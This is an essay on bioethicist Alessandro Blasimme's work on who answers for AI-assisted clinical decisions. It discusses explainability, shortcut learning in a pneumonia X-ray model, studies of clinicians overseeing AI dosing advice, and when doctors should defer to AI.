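# Alessandro Blasimme on accountability and responsibility for AI-assisted clinical decisions

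## Blasimme's work and the question of who answers for a clinical decision

Alessandro Blasimme is a bioethicist at ETH Zurich who studies how societies should govern new medical technologies. Part of his work concerns artificial intelligence in the clinic, especially software that learns from the records of past patients and offers doctors a diagnosis, a prognosis or a suggested treatment. If a doctor follows such software and the patient is harmed, somebody has to explain what happened, and somebody may have to pay compensation. It could be the doctor, the hospital, the company that built the software or the regulator that allowed it onto the market. Blasimme and various co-authors have examined this question from several angles since 2018.

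Blasimme's *Curriculum Vitae ac Studiorum*, dated April 2023, lists a first degree in philosophy from La Sapienza University of Rome (2006), with a dissertation on how a democracy should deal with moral disagreement, and a master's in practical ethics and bioethics (2007). In 2012 he finished a doctorate on the governance of stem cell innovation at the European School of Molecular Medicine in Milan, where he spent part of his time in molecular biology laboratories. He then held research posts at INSERM, the French national institute for medical research, at Harvard's Kennedy School and at the University of Zurich. He moved to ETH Zurich in 2017 and has held a permanent post there since 2019, as senior scientist in the ethics and epistemology of medicine.

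The Stavros Niarchos Foundation's 2026 profile *Alessandro Blasimme*, published for the SNF Nostos event, describes his research as a mix of normative bioethics and empirical work. Normative bioethics concerns what people ought to do. The empirical work consists largely of talking to patients, clinicians, and those who build or regulate the technology. Readers have to keep the two apart, since what a stroke doctor tells an interviewer is evidence of what stroke doctors think, and the researchers may not agree.

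### The main texts

In *Machine learning in medicine*, Vayena, Blasimme and Cohen (2018) asked what conditions machine-learning software must meet before patients and clinicians can reasonably trust it, and called for clearer rules on the liability of hospitals, physicians and developers. In *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) argued that software that advises doctors must let them reconstruct why it produced a given prediction.

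In *Towards Adaptive Governance in Big Data Health Research* (2021), Vayena and Blasimme asked how ethics committees, data controllers and similar bodies can oversee research on very large collections of health data when no single regulator is in charge. The paper has little to do with bedside care, but the "distributed form of accountability" they wanted is obviously relevant to hospitals. In *Expectations and attitudes towards medical artificial intelligence* (2023), Amann and colleagues, including Vayena and Blasimme, asked stroke survivors, relatives and health professionals what they expected of medical AI. The participants said a good deal about who should be responsible for it.

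*The Ethics of AI in Biomedical Research, Patient Care, and Public Health* (Blasimme and Vayena, 2020) covers the whole field in one chapter. In *A Systemic Approach to the Oversight of Machine Learning Clinical Translation*, Vayena and Blasimme (2022) extended their thinking about research oversight to machine learning entering clinical use.

None of the four main texts is primarily about who answers for a clinical decision. The 2018 article has two sentences specifically on liability. The 2020 article covers it as the last of three legal topics, after informed consent and the approval of medical devices. In the 2023 study, responsibility is part of one theme among several. So readers have to piece together Blasimme's position on accountability from passages that he and others wrote for somewhat different purposes.

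All four texts are joint work, as is nearly everything Blasimme has written on medical AI. He is listed second on the first three and last of six on the stroke study. Effy Vayena, from the same ETH laboratory, co-authored all four. I. Glenn Cohen, who joined them in 2018, is at Harvard Law School, and two of the co-authors in 2020 and 2023 came from a group at the Charité hospital in Berlin that works on medical AI. Only the stroke study gives much detail about who did what. Amann conducted nearly all the interviews and made the first pass through the transcripts, and then she and Blasimme grouped the material into themes. For the other three texts, an outsider cannot tell who contributed which argument, so it is safest to credit the views to Blasimme and colleagues as a group.

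Blasimme seems to have published little since 2023 that bears on who answers for a clinical decision. The closest work is *Sync fast and solve things* (Landers, Blasimme and Vayena, 2024), a study with 46 people involved in bringing digital health products into use, which collected their best practices for doing so responsibly. But "responsible" has a different sense there. *Stuck in translation*, a 2023 article on the obstacles to responsible digital health, adopts a definition of the term as a deliberate effort to make technology that results from ethical decisions and suits the values and well-being of the people it affects. A company could do all of that without settling who answers for a missed diagnosis. For 2026, the SNF Nostos profile mentions Blasimme's part in an ETH exhibition, which has little to do with clinical liability.

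### What the software takes in and gives out

A clinical decision support system is software that helps a clinician with diagnosis, prognosis or choice of treatment. Older systems compare a patient's details with rules that experts wrote and report any match. A pharmacist and a programmer might, for instance, write a rule that shows a warning whenever a doctor prescribes a certain antibiotic to a patient on blood thinners. If the warning is mistaken, someone can find the rule, read it and ask who wrote it. But readable rules can still be unsafe. Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, point out that the knowledge in such a system can be incomplete, contradictory, out of date or wrong, and that patients can come to harm as a result.

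Developers build an AI-based system from the records of past patients rather than from a rule book of this sort. The records include scans, blood values, ages, and the known outcome, which is whether each patient turned out to have had a stroke. The developers feed these records into a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, sometimes millions in a neural network. A training procedure compares the function's output with the known outcome, adjusts the numbers slightly to bring the output closer, and repeats this many times. The developers then check how often the function gets known cases right. If it does so often enough, they treat it as ready for new patients. According to Verdicchio and Perin, people still set the goal, but the rules for reaching it take shape inside the function, and no programmer writes them.

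In use, the system takes in data about one patient and produces a prediction or a recommendation, such as a 4% probability of stroke. That figure alone doesn't determine whether to order another scan. Someone has to choose the probability at which the screen shows an alert. Raising this threshold means more strokes occur without an alert, but lowering it means more healthy people get needless scans. The doctor who sees the screen may not know that anyone made this choice.

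An AI system's output can be far removed from its input. Vayena and colleagues imagined a product that predicts genetic mutations from microscope images of tumours. Its users would not know which features of the image the prediction relies on, or how those features are biologically connected to the mutations.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Responsibility means having a duty over a decision and being open to praise or blame for how one carries it out. Accountability is the obligation to explain and justify the decision to others who may judge it. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm. People use the three words almost interchangeably in ordinary speech and in a fair amount of the writing on medical AI.

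The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, distinguishes accountability from liability. In a statement quoted by Verdicchio and Perin, it defines accountability as an "obligation to provide an account" and liability as an "obligation to compensate damages". The group includes both in a broad sense of moral responsibility, along with causing an event, deserving praise or blame, and having the duties that come with a social role. Responsibility in the narrower sense covers only the blame and the duties.

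An invented case shows how accountability and responsibility can differ. A 41-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department, dizzy and unsteady. The doctor suspects a stroke and runs her scan through the hospital's software, which returns a low probability. The doctor drops the idea and sends her home with tablets for an inner-ear complaint. Two days later she returns with a stroke that has permanently damaged her balance. An inquiry finds that the developer trained the software almost entirely on patients over 65, and that it performs poorly on younger ones.

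The doctor is accountable because she has to explain to the patient, her head of department and perhaps a medical board why she gave a low score more weight than an unsteady walk. The hospital is liable, assuming the law in this country requires it to pay for its staff's mistakes. The developer bears a good part of the responsibility because its data were at fault, although it has so far explained nothing and paid nothing. The doctor also bears some responsibility because the decision was hers. How much depends on whether a careful colleague would have sent the patient home on the same evidence. If the developer had printed a warning about younger patients in the manual and the hospital had never passed it on, much of the blame would move to the hospital, but the doctor would still have to explain the decision to the patient.

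Blasimme's joint papers do not always distinguish accountability from responsibility. Amann and colleagues report from their stroke interviews that participants want clinicians to be the ones "held accountable", and shortly afterwards they describe clinicians as the people others expect to be "morally and legally responsible". These phrases contain three claims, about accountability, moral responsibility and legal responsibility, and a reader could reasonably accept the first and doubt the other two. For example, a doctor who could not have known about the training data may owe the patient an explanation without deserving blame or owing her money.

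### Why the older picture comes under strain

On the traditional view, one doctor examines the patient, decides, and answers for the decision, though others contribute test results and opinions. Blaming someone usually requires that they had some control over what happened and knew, or could have found out, what they were doing. A doctor who misreads a scan unaided normally meets both conditions.

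Learning software mostly affects what the doctor can know. She sees the score but cannot follow how the system reached it. Proper testing does not fully make up for this, because, as Amann and colleagues explain, even a fully validated system still makes mistakes. Some errors are random, because medical data contain noise and recording slips that no developer can remove completely. Others are systematic, because the training data did not represent some group of patients, so the system repeatedly goes wrong for that group. Good testing makes both kinds rarer. But if it shows that a system is right for 95% of 10,000 patients, the system is still wrong for 500, and the doctor cannot tell from the percentage whether tonight's patient is one of them. In the invented case the error was systematic, and someone could have discovered it beforehand, but the doctor on the night shift was hardly in a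 position to do so.

An obvious objection is that medicine has long lived with this. Few doctors could check a laboratory result themselves. One clinician in the stroke interviews made much the same point about monitoring software already in use, saying that there was no way to verify its output and that the doctor would be blamed for an error anyway. On this view, doctors answer for relying on a tool sensibly and have never had to answer for how it works.

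The objection has some force, and it probably shows that opacity alone does not undermine the older view of responsibility. But the tool now supplies more of the judgement. A blood value is one piece of evidence, which the doctor still has to weigh against the rest. A statement that this patient is probably not having a stroke is close to the decision itself, and a doctor who sets it aside needs a reason.

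The number of people involved makes this harder. Verdicchio and Perin describe the networks of persons, organisations and artefacts that form around a diagnostic system as people design, develop and use it. The low score in the invented case depended on the hospitals that supplied the records, the specialists who labelled the scans, the engineers, whoever set the alert level, the regulator who approved the product and the managers who bought it. Each of them may have done a small job reasonably well. The engineers cannot fully trace the output either because, as Verdicchio and Perin write, what happens inside such a system is too complex and too quick for programmers to keep in check. The doctor did not understand the software, and the people who shaped it never met the patient. When a harm occurs and no person seems to meet the usual conditions for being held responsible, philosophers speak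 of a responsibility gap.

Some philosophers have been open to something like letting the system itself fill the gap. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, for example, argued that artificial agents can count as moral agents even though they have no minds. Verdicchio and Perin disagree. They argue that holding someone responsible is useful because it motivates people to keep to the rules, and that it can do so only if both the wrongdoer and everyone else can see the act as the wrongdoer's own. For this, an agent needs a normal ability to deliberate and an awareness of its decisions as its own. In their view, AI systems lack that awareness, so punishing one would convey nothing to anybody. They also worry that blaming a machine may take blame off the people who built and used it. They would treat a dangerous system as a matter of prevention, by suspending it, reprogramming it, or destroying it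 and banning its use.

One can doubt their account of awareness and still find the practical worry convincing. That worry leaves only humans and their institutions to answer for a clinical decision, and Blasimme and colleagues also consider only these. In 2020 they concluded that medical AI makes developers, clinicians and legislators reconsider their roles and responsibilities, and that nobody could do this well without explainability.

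## Explainability as a condition of responsible clinical judgement

In their 2020 paper, Amann and colleagues base their case for explainability largely on the duty not to harm patients. Even a well-tested system makes random and systematic errors, so a doctor who relies on one may injure a patient and has to watch for mistakes. An explanation shows her which inputs led to a prediction, and if they make no medical sense, she has reason to question it. Developers can already produce such explanations, at least for the main inputs, and Amann and colleagues conclude that they should, unless there is a stronger reason not to. Leaving the explanation out, they write, would mean "intentionally undermining" the doctor's ability to catch wrongly classified cases.

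Amann and colleagues expect explanations to expose errors mostly when the errors are systematic. Suppose the stroke software in the invented case gave its low score because the scan showed none of the worn blood vessels common in older stroke patients. A doctor who saw that explanation could object that nobody would expect worn vessels in a 41-year-old. Random errors are harder to spot from an explanation. If a nurse types a blood pressure of 118 instead of 181, the explanation will list blood pressure among the important inputs, which is sensible, but the prediction may still be wrong. Amann and colleagues admit that such an error will probably go unnoticed if the doctor agrees with the software.

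### The comparison with laboratory tests

Doctors rely on blood tests every day without asking for an explanation of each result. Amann and colleagues respond to this point by distinguishing two levels of explanation. A first-level explanation describes how a system reaches its conclusions in general, such as the chemistry behind a blood test or a ranking of the inputs that matter most to an AI system. A second-level explanation, which laboratory tests don't provide, shows which inputs mattered for one patient's prediction.

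Amann and colleagues hold AI to a demand that laboratory tests do not have to meet. Their main reason is that AI can meet it, since second-level explanations "will regularly be available" for AI systems. They also let the demand vary with the risk, so a general explanation may be enough for some uses while others need one for each patient. But availability is a weak reason by itself. If two tools are equally safe, it would be odd to hold one of them to a stricter standard just because it can meet that standard.

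There are good reasons to expect more explanation of AI systems than of conventional tests. Giorgetti, Contissa and Basile (2025), in *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship*, point out that conventional tests usually have years of research and broad scientific approval behind them, and that they don't suggest a diagnosis. AI systems may also perform worse when moved from one hospital to another. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on both sides of the debate. One that they quote describes a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during training but could not grade many images at a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor.

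### The X-ray example

Amann and colleagues illustrate the danger with a model from Mount Sinai hospital in New York. They report that the model separated high-risk from lower-risk patients very well on X-ray images, but that its performance "plummeted" outside the hospital. It had learned to recognise the X-ray machine that the hospital used for its intensive care patients. Amann and colleagues argue that explanations would let developers discover such flaws before a product reaches clinical testing.

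The original study is somewhat different. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had 158,323 images from Mount Sinai, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They scored each model by the chance that it would rank a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table compares the scores on new images of a model trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images with those of a crude rule that ranked patients only by hospital.

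| What made the ranking | New images from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Mount Sinai and NIH, mixed | 0.931 |
| Trained model | Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| Trained model | NIH only | 0.733 |
| Trained model | Indiana | 0.815 |
| Hospital alone | Mount Sinai and NIH, mixed | 0.861 |

About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against roughly 1% at the NIH. A model that could tell the hospitals apart could therefore do well on the mixed images without looking at the lungs. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time for these two. They also varied how common pneumonia was at each hospital in the training data. When it was equally common at both, the model scored about the same on images from those hospitals (0.739) as on images from Indiana (0.732). When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai,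 it scored 0.899 on images from the two hospitals and 0.641 on those from Indiana.

The shortcut was real, but Amann and colleagues overstate it when they write that the system could distinguish "only which machine was used". The model still did far better than guesswork within a single hospital, where identifying the hospital doesn't help, so it must have learned something else too.

An explanation also probably would not have revealed the problem. Zech and colleagues made heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced a network most. On some images, the map for the hospital-naming network highlighted a metal marker that technicians place in the corner, which is the sort of clue Amann and colleagues have in mind. But in a typical NIH image, about 36 of 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, and a doctor learns little from a map that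 marks most of the image. Only after looking through images by hand did the researchers discover that Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used different makes of scanner. They called heat maps "inexact" and recommended testing at a variety of outside hospitals. The example therefore supports using explanations as one of a developer's checks, but it supports outside testing more strongly.

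### Consent, values and fairness

Amann and colleagues also argue from patient autonomy. A patient who consents to an MRI scan needs to hear its core principles and risks, though not every detail, and they say doctors cannot explain even this much about an opaque system. Yet they also say a doctor should at least be able to explain what the system takes in and puts out, and how it learned from examples. A doctor could explain both for a completely opaque network, because neither requires knowing why a particular patient got a score of 4%.

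Blackman and Veerapen have a stronger answer for the patient who learns afterwards that a recommendation came from an opaque system and asks for the reasons. They say a doctor who weighed the software against other evidence can still explain her own reasoning, and a doctor with no other evidence couldn't have judged the software's explanation anyway. The second claim seems too strong. A doctor with no other test results still knows that the make of the scanner has nothing to do with the patient's lungs, so she could reject an explanation that relied on it. But Blackman and Veerapen are right that patients often consent without knowing causes. They cite estimates that up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms, and nobody concludes that these patients cannot consent to treatment.

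The autonomy argument also concerns the goal a system is designed to serve. Software built to maximise survival may recommend aggressive treatment to a patient who cares more about avoiding suffering. Amann and colleagues favour "value-flexible" AI, which would offer options to suit different priorities, and they call explainability a necessary step towards it because patients must see which variables count. This conflates the variables a system uses with the goal it serves. A list showing that age and kidney function mattered most would not reveal that the developer had chosen survival as the goal. The developer could simply state the goal, even for an opaque system, but giving the patient a real choice would also require designing the system to offer one.

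On justice, Amann and colleagues hope that explanations will help developers and clinicians notice when a system relies on features that disadvantage some group. Blackman and Veerapen object that explaining a system does not improve the data behind it. This is true, but the 2020 claim was about detecting bias, and a developer who sees the bias can look for better data. Developers can also compare error rates between groups without any explanation. In the invented case, telling the doctor that nearly all the training patients were over 65 would have helped her at least as much as explaining her patient's score.

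### How necessary is it?

Amann and colleagues conclude in their 2020 paper that explainability is "a necessary requirement", but in its legal part they write that performance is sufficient only where "it is not possible to provide explainability". Taken literally, these claims conflict. If explainability is necessary, a hospital may not use a system that nobody can explain, however accurate it is, but the second claim would allow the hospital to use such a system if it performed well enough.

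On the more charitable reading, developers must provide explanations whenever they can. This fits the argument from harm, which also applies only where an explanation is possible. It fits less well with the passage where Amann and colleagues find it "hard to imagine" how any black box could satisfy the duty to do the best for patients.

The size of the exception depends on what counts as an explanation. A person can follow some models directly, such as a formula that adds up weighted risk factors. For a neural network, developers usually run a separate method afterwards that approximates what the network did, called a post hoc explanation. If any rough approximation counts, almost every system is explainable and the exception covers very little, but if only a faithful account counts, many neural networks fall under the exception and good performance would be enough for them. Amann and colleagues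 consider directly readable models more accurate as explanations and think some approximations have value, but they don't say how good an approximation has to be.

Julia Amann and Vince Madai, two of Blasimme's four co-authors on the 2020 paper, later took a more cautious line without him in *To explain or not to explain* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022). The paper examines software that listens to emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerts the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest. In tests on past calls, the software recognised more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did, and faster. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers who had the software did not recognise a significantly larger share than those without it, because they rarely acted on its alerts. It raised many false alarms and never showed which part of the call had triggered an alert. An explanation might have helped the dispatchers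 trust it, but they had very little time to read one. Amann and colleagues conclude that each system needs its own assessment of whether explanations would add anything, a position that is easier to defend than a general requirement.

### Whether accuracy is enough

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should put accuracy ahead of explanation. Blackman and Veerapen quote his argument at length and describe him as a figurehead for that side. He pointed out that doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work, and that careful trials have frequently proved more reliable than theories. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because of a theory about how cancer spreads, until trials showed that the theory was false. A less accurate system also harms or kills some patients, even if everyone can follow its reasoning.

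Amann and colleagues accept that doctors often rely on experience alone, but reply that this doesn't justify doing without an explanation where one is possible. Their reply works if providing an explanation has no drawbacks. If it requires a simpler and less accurate model, someone has to weigh the errors the explanation will help doctors catch against the extra errors the model will make, and the 2020 paper doesn't explain how to do this.

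Blackman and Veerapen try to settle the matter with mathematics. Explainable algorithms are a subset of all possible algorithms, and the best member of a subset cannot beat the best member of the whole set. This is correct, but the two may well be equal, and the argument doesn't show how large the gap is in a real case. It also concerns the best algorithm that could exist, whereas hospitals have to choose among those that developers have built.

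One example from their review favours explanation. A model that predicted how dangerous pneumonia would be for each patient counted asthma as lowering the risk. Patients with asthma had done well in the records because hospitals had given them intensive care. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would probably have seemed to confirm this mistaken pattern, but anyone who could see how the model used asthma would have been alarmed. London answered that even a simple system would have learned the true relationship if its data had included the treatments. That may be so, but someone would first have to notice that the treatments were missing.

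Blackman and Veerapen conclude that the arguments so far do not show that explainability is necessary as long as a clinician makes the decision, but they find the case against opaque systems that decide alone convincing. Their review, published in the same journal as the 2020 paper, seems right about the strict claim of necessity. The asthma case still gives developers a good reason to provide explanations where they can.

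### Whether explanations help doctors catch errors

All this assumes that the explanation is true to the system, which post hoc methods don't guarantee. In their 2022 paper, Amann and colleagues warn that an approximation may rely on different inputs from the model it describes, and that vendors could use attractive explanations to make a system look fairer than it is. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (2026) replies that human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement, and people rely on them anyway. It cites an experiment by Julian Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists working with AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they also saw heat maps. But the article grants that such explanations may not reliably reveal when a system depends on a spurious clue, which is what Amann and colleagues wanted explanations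 to reveal in the X-ray example.

Other experiments have been less encouraging. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each doctor worked through 16 cases on a computer, four of them for practice. In some cases the doctor saw only the patient's data. In others the doctor also saw what colleagues had prescribed for similar patients, a dose suggested by AI, or that dose with an explanation.

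The AI's suggestion moved the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from what doctors chose without help, and by 85 when it came with an explanation. For the blood pressure drug, the shift was the same with or without an explanation. Doctors who called the explanations useful did not follow the explained advice any more closely than the others did.

Critics of explainability cite this result from Nagendran and colleagues, who measured only how far doctors moved towards the AI's recommended dose. The researchers could not count how many errors the doctors caught, because sepsis has no agreed correct dose. A good explanation of bad advice ought to make doctors follow it less, so moving towards the AI does not show that an explanation helped. The explanations also did little to justify the doses. The system sorted patients into 750 groups and recommended a dose for each group, and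 the explanation showed why a patient belonged to a group by listing five respects in which the patient was typical of it. Several doctors complained that the listed factors made no physiological sense.

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, came closer to testing whether doctors catch errors. They had 38 doctors each see six cases in a simulated ward, with a mannequin as the patient. In two of the cases, the AI's advice, which the researchers had made up, was dangerously high or low. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The screen also showed four kinds of explanation, and eye-tracking glasses recorded where the doctors looked, though the glasses worked for only half of them. The doctors looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, but they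 paid no more attention to the explanations. Every doctor had explanations available, so the experiment cannot show how they would have done without them. It suggests that they recognised bad advice mostly from what they already knew about sepsis, which may be harder when the advice is only slightly wrong.

Recent reviews are also mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which clinicians got both correct and incorrect advice. Those who saw explanations were better overall at accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. The same review found signs in a few studies that clinicians relied too much on AI, particularly when an explanation was very reassuring or time was short. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, from 2025, found that clinicians' prior attitude to AI and the correctness of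 its advice had more consistent effects than explanations did.

Language models make the question of faithfulness more pressing. Amann and colleagues wrote about natural-language explanations in 2020, and a language model can now produce a fluent one for any answer it gives. In *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) warn that clinicians may rate a model's reasoning highly even when the text does not reflect how the model computed its answer. They describe a test in which language models assessed thyroid ultrasound findings expressed both in words and in numbers, and often gave inconsistent results for the two versions. By Amann and colleagues' definition, a written rationale explains a prediction only if it lets the reader reconstruct why the system made it, which fluent writing does not show. Stan and colleagues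 recommend comparing how many errors clinicians detect with and without explanations, while keeping the AI's predictions the same.

### Explanations and blame

Explanations may also change whom people blame. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) start from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that blaming someone means responding to their reasons for acting. A system that appears to give reasons may therefore seem like something people can blame, which draws attention away from those who built it. They worry that companies could exploit this effect. Still, they consider explainable systems necessary for responsible use, and they are mainly concerned with algorithms that in practice make the decision themselves. When a doctor makes the decision, people can blame the doctor.

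An explanation of an AI system's prediction may be riskier for the doctor than for the developer. Blackman and Veerapen quote a thought experiment in which the same faulty prediction harms a patient in two scenarios that differ only in how well the doctor could interpret the system. Many people would probably blame the doctor more when she had an explanation, because she had a better chance of seeing the mistake. That is fair if the explanation pointed to something odd and she had time to read it. But if explanations help doctors as little as they seem to have in the sepsis experiments, a hospital that adds one may increase the doctor's share of the blame without much improving her ability to prevent the harm.

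## Human oversight and the clinician's authority to disagree

An explanation matters most when the software's output differs from what the doctor would have concluded alone. Suppose the doctor in the invented case had still suspected a stroke after seeing the low score. In a 2020 paper, Amann and colleagues admit that such cases are hard to resolve. They describe the problem as one of epistemic authority, the standing of a person or system whose judgement others have good reason to accept. The doctor must decide whether an opaque system has enough of this authority for her to give up her own view.

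Two doctors who disagree can ask each other for reasons. If a neurologist thinks the patient has an inner-ear problem, the emergency doctor can ask why, and may learn that the neurologist never heard about the unsteady walk. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a systematic review, notes that doctors learn to settle disagreements this way and may find each other's blind spots. An opaque system gives the doctor a score and perhaps a figure for its overall accuracy, but she can't judge from these how well it works for patients like the one she is treating.

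Amann and colleagues rely here on Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens, who argued that an opaque system gives a doctor too little evidence to justify deferring to it. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) cites the same article for nearly the opposite view, that deferring "would seem like a reasonable choice" because the algorithm has probably learned from several experts. Grote and Berens held both views. They thought deferring would appeal to doctors and might even be sensible for a beginner, but that doctors would lack proper grounds for it.

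Amann and colleagues warn that opaque systems may push doctors into defensive medicine, in which they follow the output to avoid being questioned or held accountable. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a specialist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a cyst harmless, while an AI tool marks it as probably cancer. If she accepts the output, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision, and she may be liable for the delay if the tool was right. The biopsy is therefore safer for her, even if she is fairly sure that the patient doesn't need it.

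An explanation is supposed to let the doctor settle the matter on medical grounds instead. She can discount a low score if it depended on something irrelevant in a 41-year-old, or change her mind if it depended on earlier dizzy spells she had overlooked in the records. Amann and colleagues stress that this works whether the doctor or the system made the mistake, though it mostly fails for random errors such as the mistyped blood pressure.

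They also write that doctors will rarely have time to analyse in depth why their judgement differs from the system's. They argue that a bare score is therefore not enough, but the lack of time also counts against explanations, which a doctor has to read and assess. A busy emergency department would need explanations that a doctor can check in seconds, a much more specific requirement than explainability.

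### What patients and clinicians wanted

The 2023 stroke study provides some evidence of who people think should make the final decision. Between September 2019 and February 2020, Amann and colleagues interviewed people in Germany and Switzerland for about 40 minutes each. Their analysis covers 34 participants: 14 health professionals, 14 stroke survivors and 6 relatives. Only seven of the professionals were physicians, and most of the others were physiotherapists or neuropsychologists. Participants talked about stroke care and what they understood by AI. The interviewer then described how a doctor might use AI software with a fictional patient, and asked what participants expected of the software.

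The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts, patient and professional associations, and other participants. This convenience sample can't show how common a view is, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have attracted people who like technology. None of the participants mentioned direct experience of medical AI. The interviewer raised ethical issues when participants did not, and did not correct their misunderstandings. Views may have changed since the interviews. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) cites a recent American Medical Association study in which two thirds of health professionals reported using AI in their work.

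The participants imagined four roles for AI. The table shows how many people in each group described each role. Many people described more than one.

| Role | What the AI would do | Professionals (of 14) | Survivors (of 14) | Relatives (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative assistant | Gather and pass on patient data | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Decision support | Offer options for the clinician to weigh | 10 | 5 | 3 |
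| Clinician's right hand | Give advice that the clinician must actively reject | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| Autonomous system | Choose the treatment, with little chance to intervene | 9 | 8 | 4 |

These counts show which roles participants thought of, not necessarily which ones they wanted. Twenty-one of the 34 participants mentioned autonomous AI, more than any other role, but few thought it realistic in the near future. The difference between decision support and the "right hand" role matters most for disagreement, because decision support lists options the doctor has to choose from anyway, while the right hand gives a recommendation the doctor has to take a step to reject. Participants expected clinicians to challenge such recommendations less often.

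Most participants wanted clinicians and patients to keep the power to decide, and thought humans should always be able to intervene. They widely agreed that responsibility currently lies with the health professional or the care team. One survivor asked who else could be responsible, and would blame an IT specialist only for something like a programming error. Some participants could imagine developers sharing responsibility when a system malfunctions. The wish for human control extends well beyond this small sample. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites an international survey in which 92.3% of patients considered it necessary for an endoscopist to oversee the AI.

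Amann and colleagues report these opinions without fully adopting them. They mention that some authors think clinicians would have a duty to defer to a system that outperformed them, but reply that clinicians seem unlikely to hand over decisions "just yet", because others still expect clinicians to be morally and legally responsible. That is a prediction about what clinicians will do, and it doesn't show that they would be right to keep the decision or that the expectation is fair.

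Their main recommendation is to fit ethical and legal demands to the role the AI plays. Liability, justice and explainability may raise different problems for software that assembles patient files than for software that recommends a treatment, and they think the debate about explainability has focused too much on diagnosis from images. Some members of the public hold a similar view. In *Cautious optimism*, a study of public attitudes to medical AI, one participant wanted a human always involved in critical areas such as healthcare but would let low-stakes applications run independently.

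The recommendation is sensible, but a system's role can change after a hospital buys it. If hurried doctors accept the top item on a list of options, the software is in practice a right hand, and rules written for decision support will be too weak for it.

### Blame without the means to check

The clinician in the stroke study had no way to verify a monitoring program and never checked its readings, but knew of no case where it had missed an irregular heartbeat. The clinician first called this deferring responsibility to the program, then withdrew the remark, saying, "if there is an error, then I still have to take the blame."

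Whether this is fair depends on what the clinician is blamed for. If nobody on the ward could have detected the missed heartbeat, it seems unfair to blame the clinician for missing it. But the clinician can reasonably be held responsible for relying on the program. It is sensible to rely on a program with a good record, but not to the point of ignoring a patient who has just fainted when the monitor shows nothing unusual.

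Expecting blame could make doctors pay closer attention, but this supports the harsher rule only for errors that attention can uncover. For other errors, the rule gives doctors a reason to avoid useful software or order needless tests.

*Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* calls oversight asymmetric when a person's responsibility and duty to verify are out of proportion to their knowledge, time or institutional power. The study considers discharge notes for newborns. A clinician remains responsible for the final text after AI has drafted it, although the family and bedside staff have much of the relevant knowledge. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue more generally that putting a "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for the safety of AI from developers to doctors.

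### The case for deferring to a better system

Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch, whose argument Pozzi and colleagues discuss, think a doctor who takes the evidence seriously will bring her verdict into line with a superior system's. They worry that this would damage patient-centred medicine, but don't think that changes what the doctor should believe. *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study on detecting skin cancer, spells out the ethical side of the argument, which is that doctors ought to act on the best information available and so can hardly justify ignoring an AI they regard as the expert.

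Invented figures show how strong this argument is. Suppose a doctor is right for 80% of patients with a possible stroke, the software is right for 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 patients, they would disagree on about 26. The software would be right for about 18 and the doctor for about 8, so a doctor who always trusted herself would do worse than one who always deferred to the software.

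Now suppose that the software is right about only 60% of patients under 50. Out of 100 such patients, the doctor and the software will disagree on 44, and the doctor will be right about 32 of them. The software's overall accuracy is therefore a reason to defer to it only when the doctor has no reason to think the patient is unusual. To know when to stop deferring, she needs to know which patients the software handles badly, and the developer or hospital can find this out by testing it on different groups.

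Bjerring and Busch allow that a doctor's practical know-how, which may be hard to put into words, can excuse her from following the system. Pozzi and colleagues object that this still treats her knowledge as second-rate. They imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of internal bleeding. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but the doctor, who can see that the patient is stable and afraid of bleeding, prefers close monitoring. No test can establish that either choice is right, because the guidelines leave the decision open and it depends partly on what the patient fears most.

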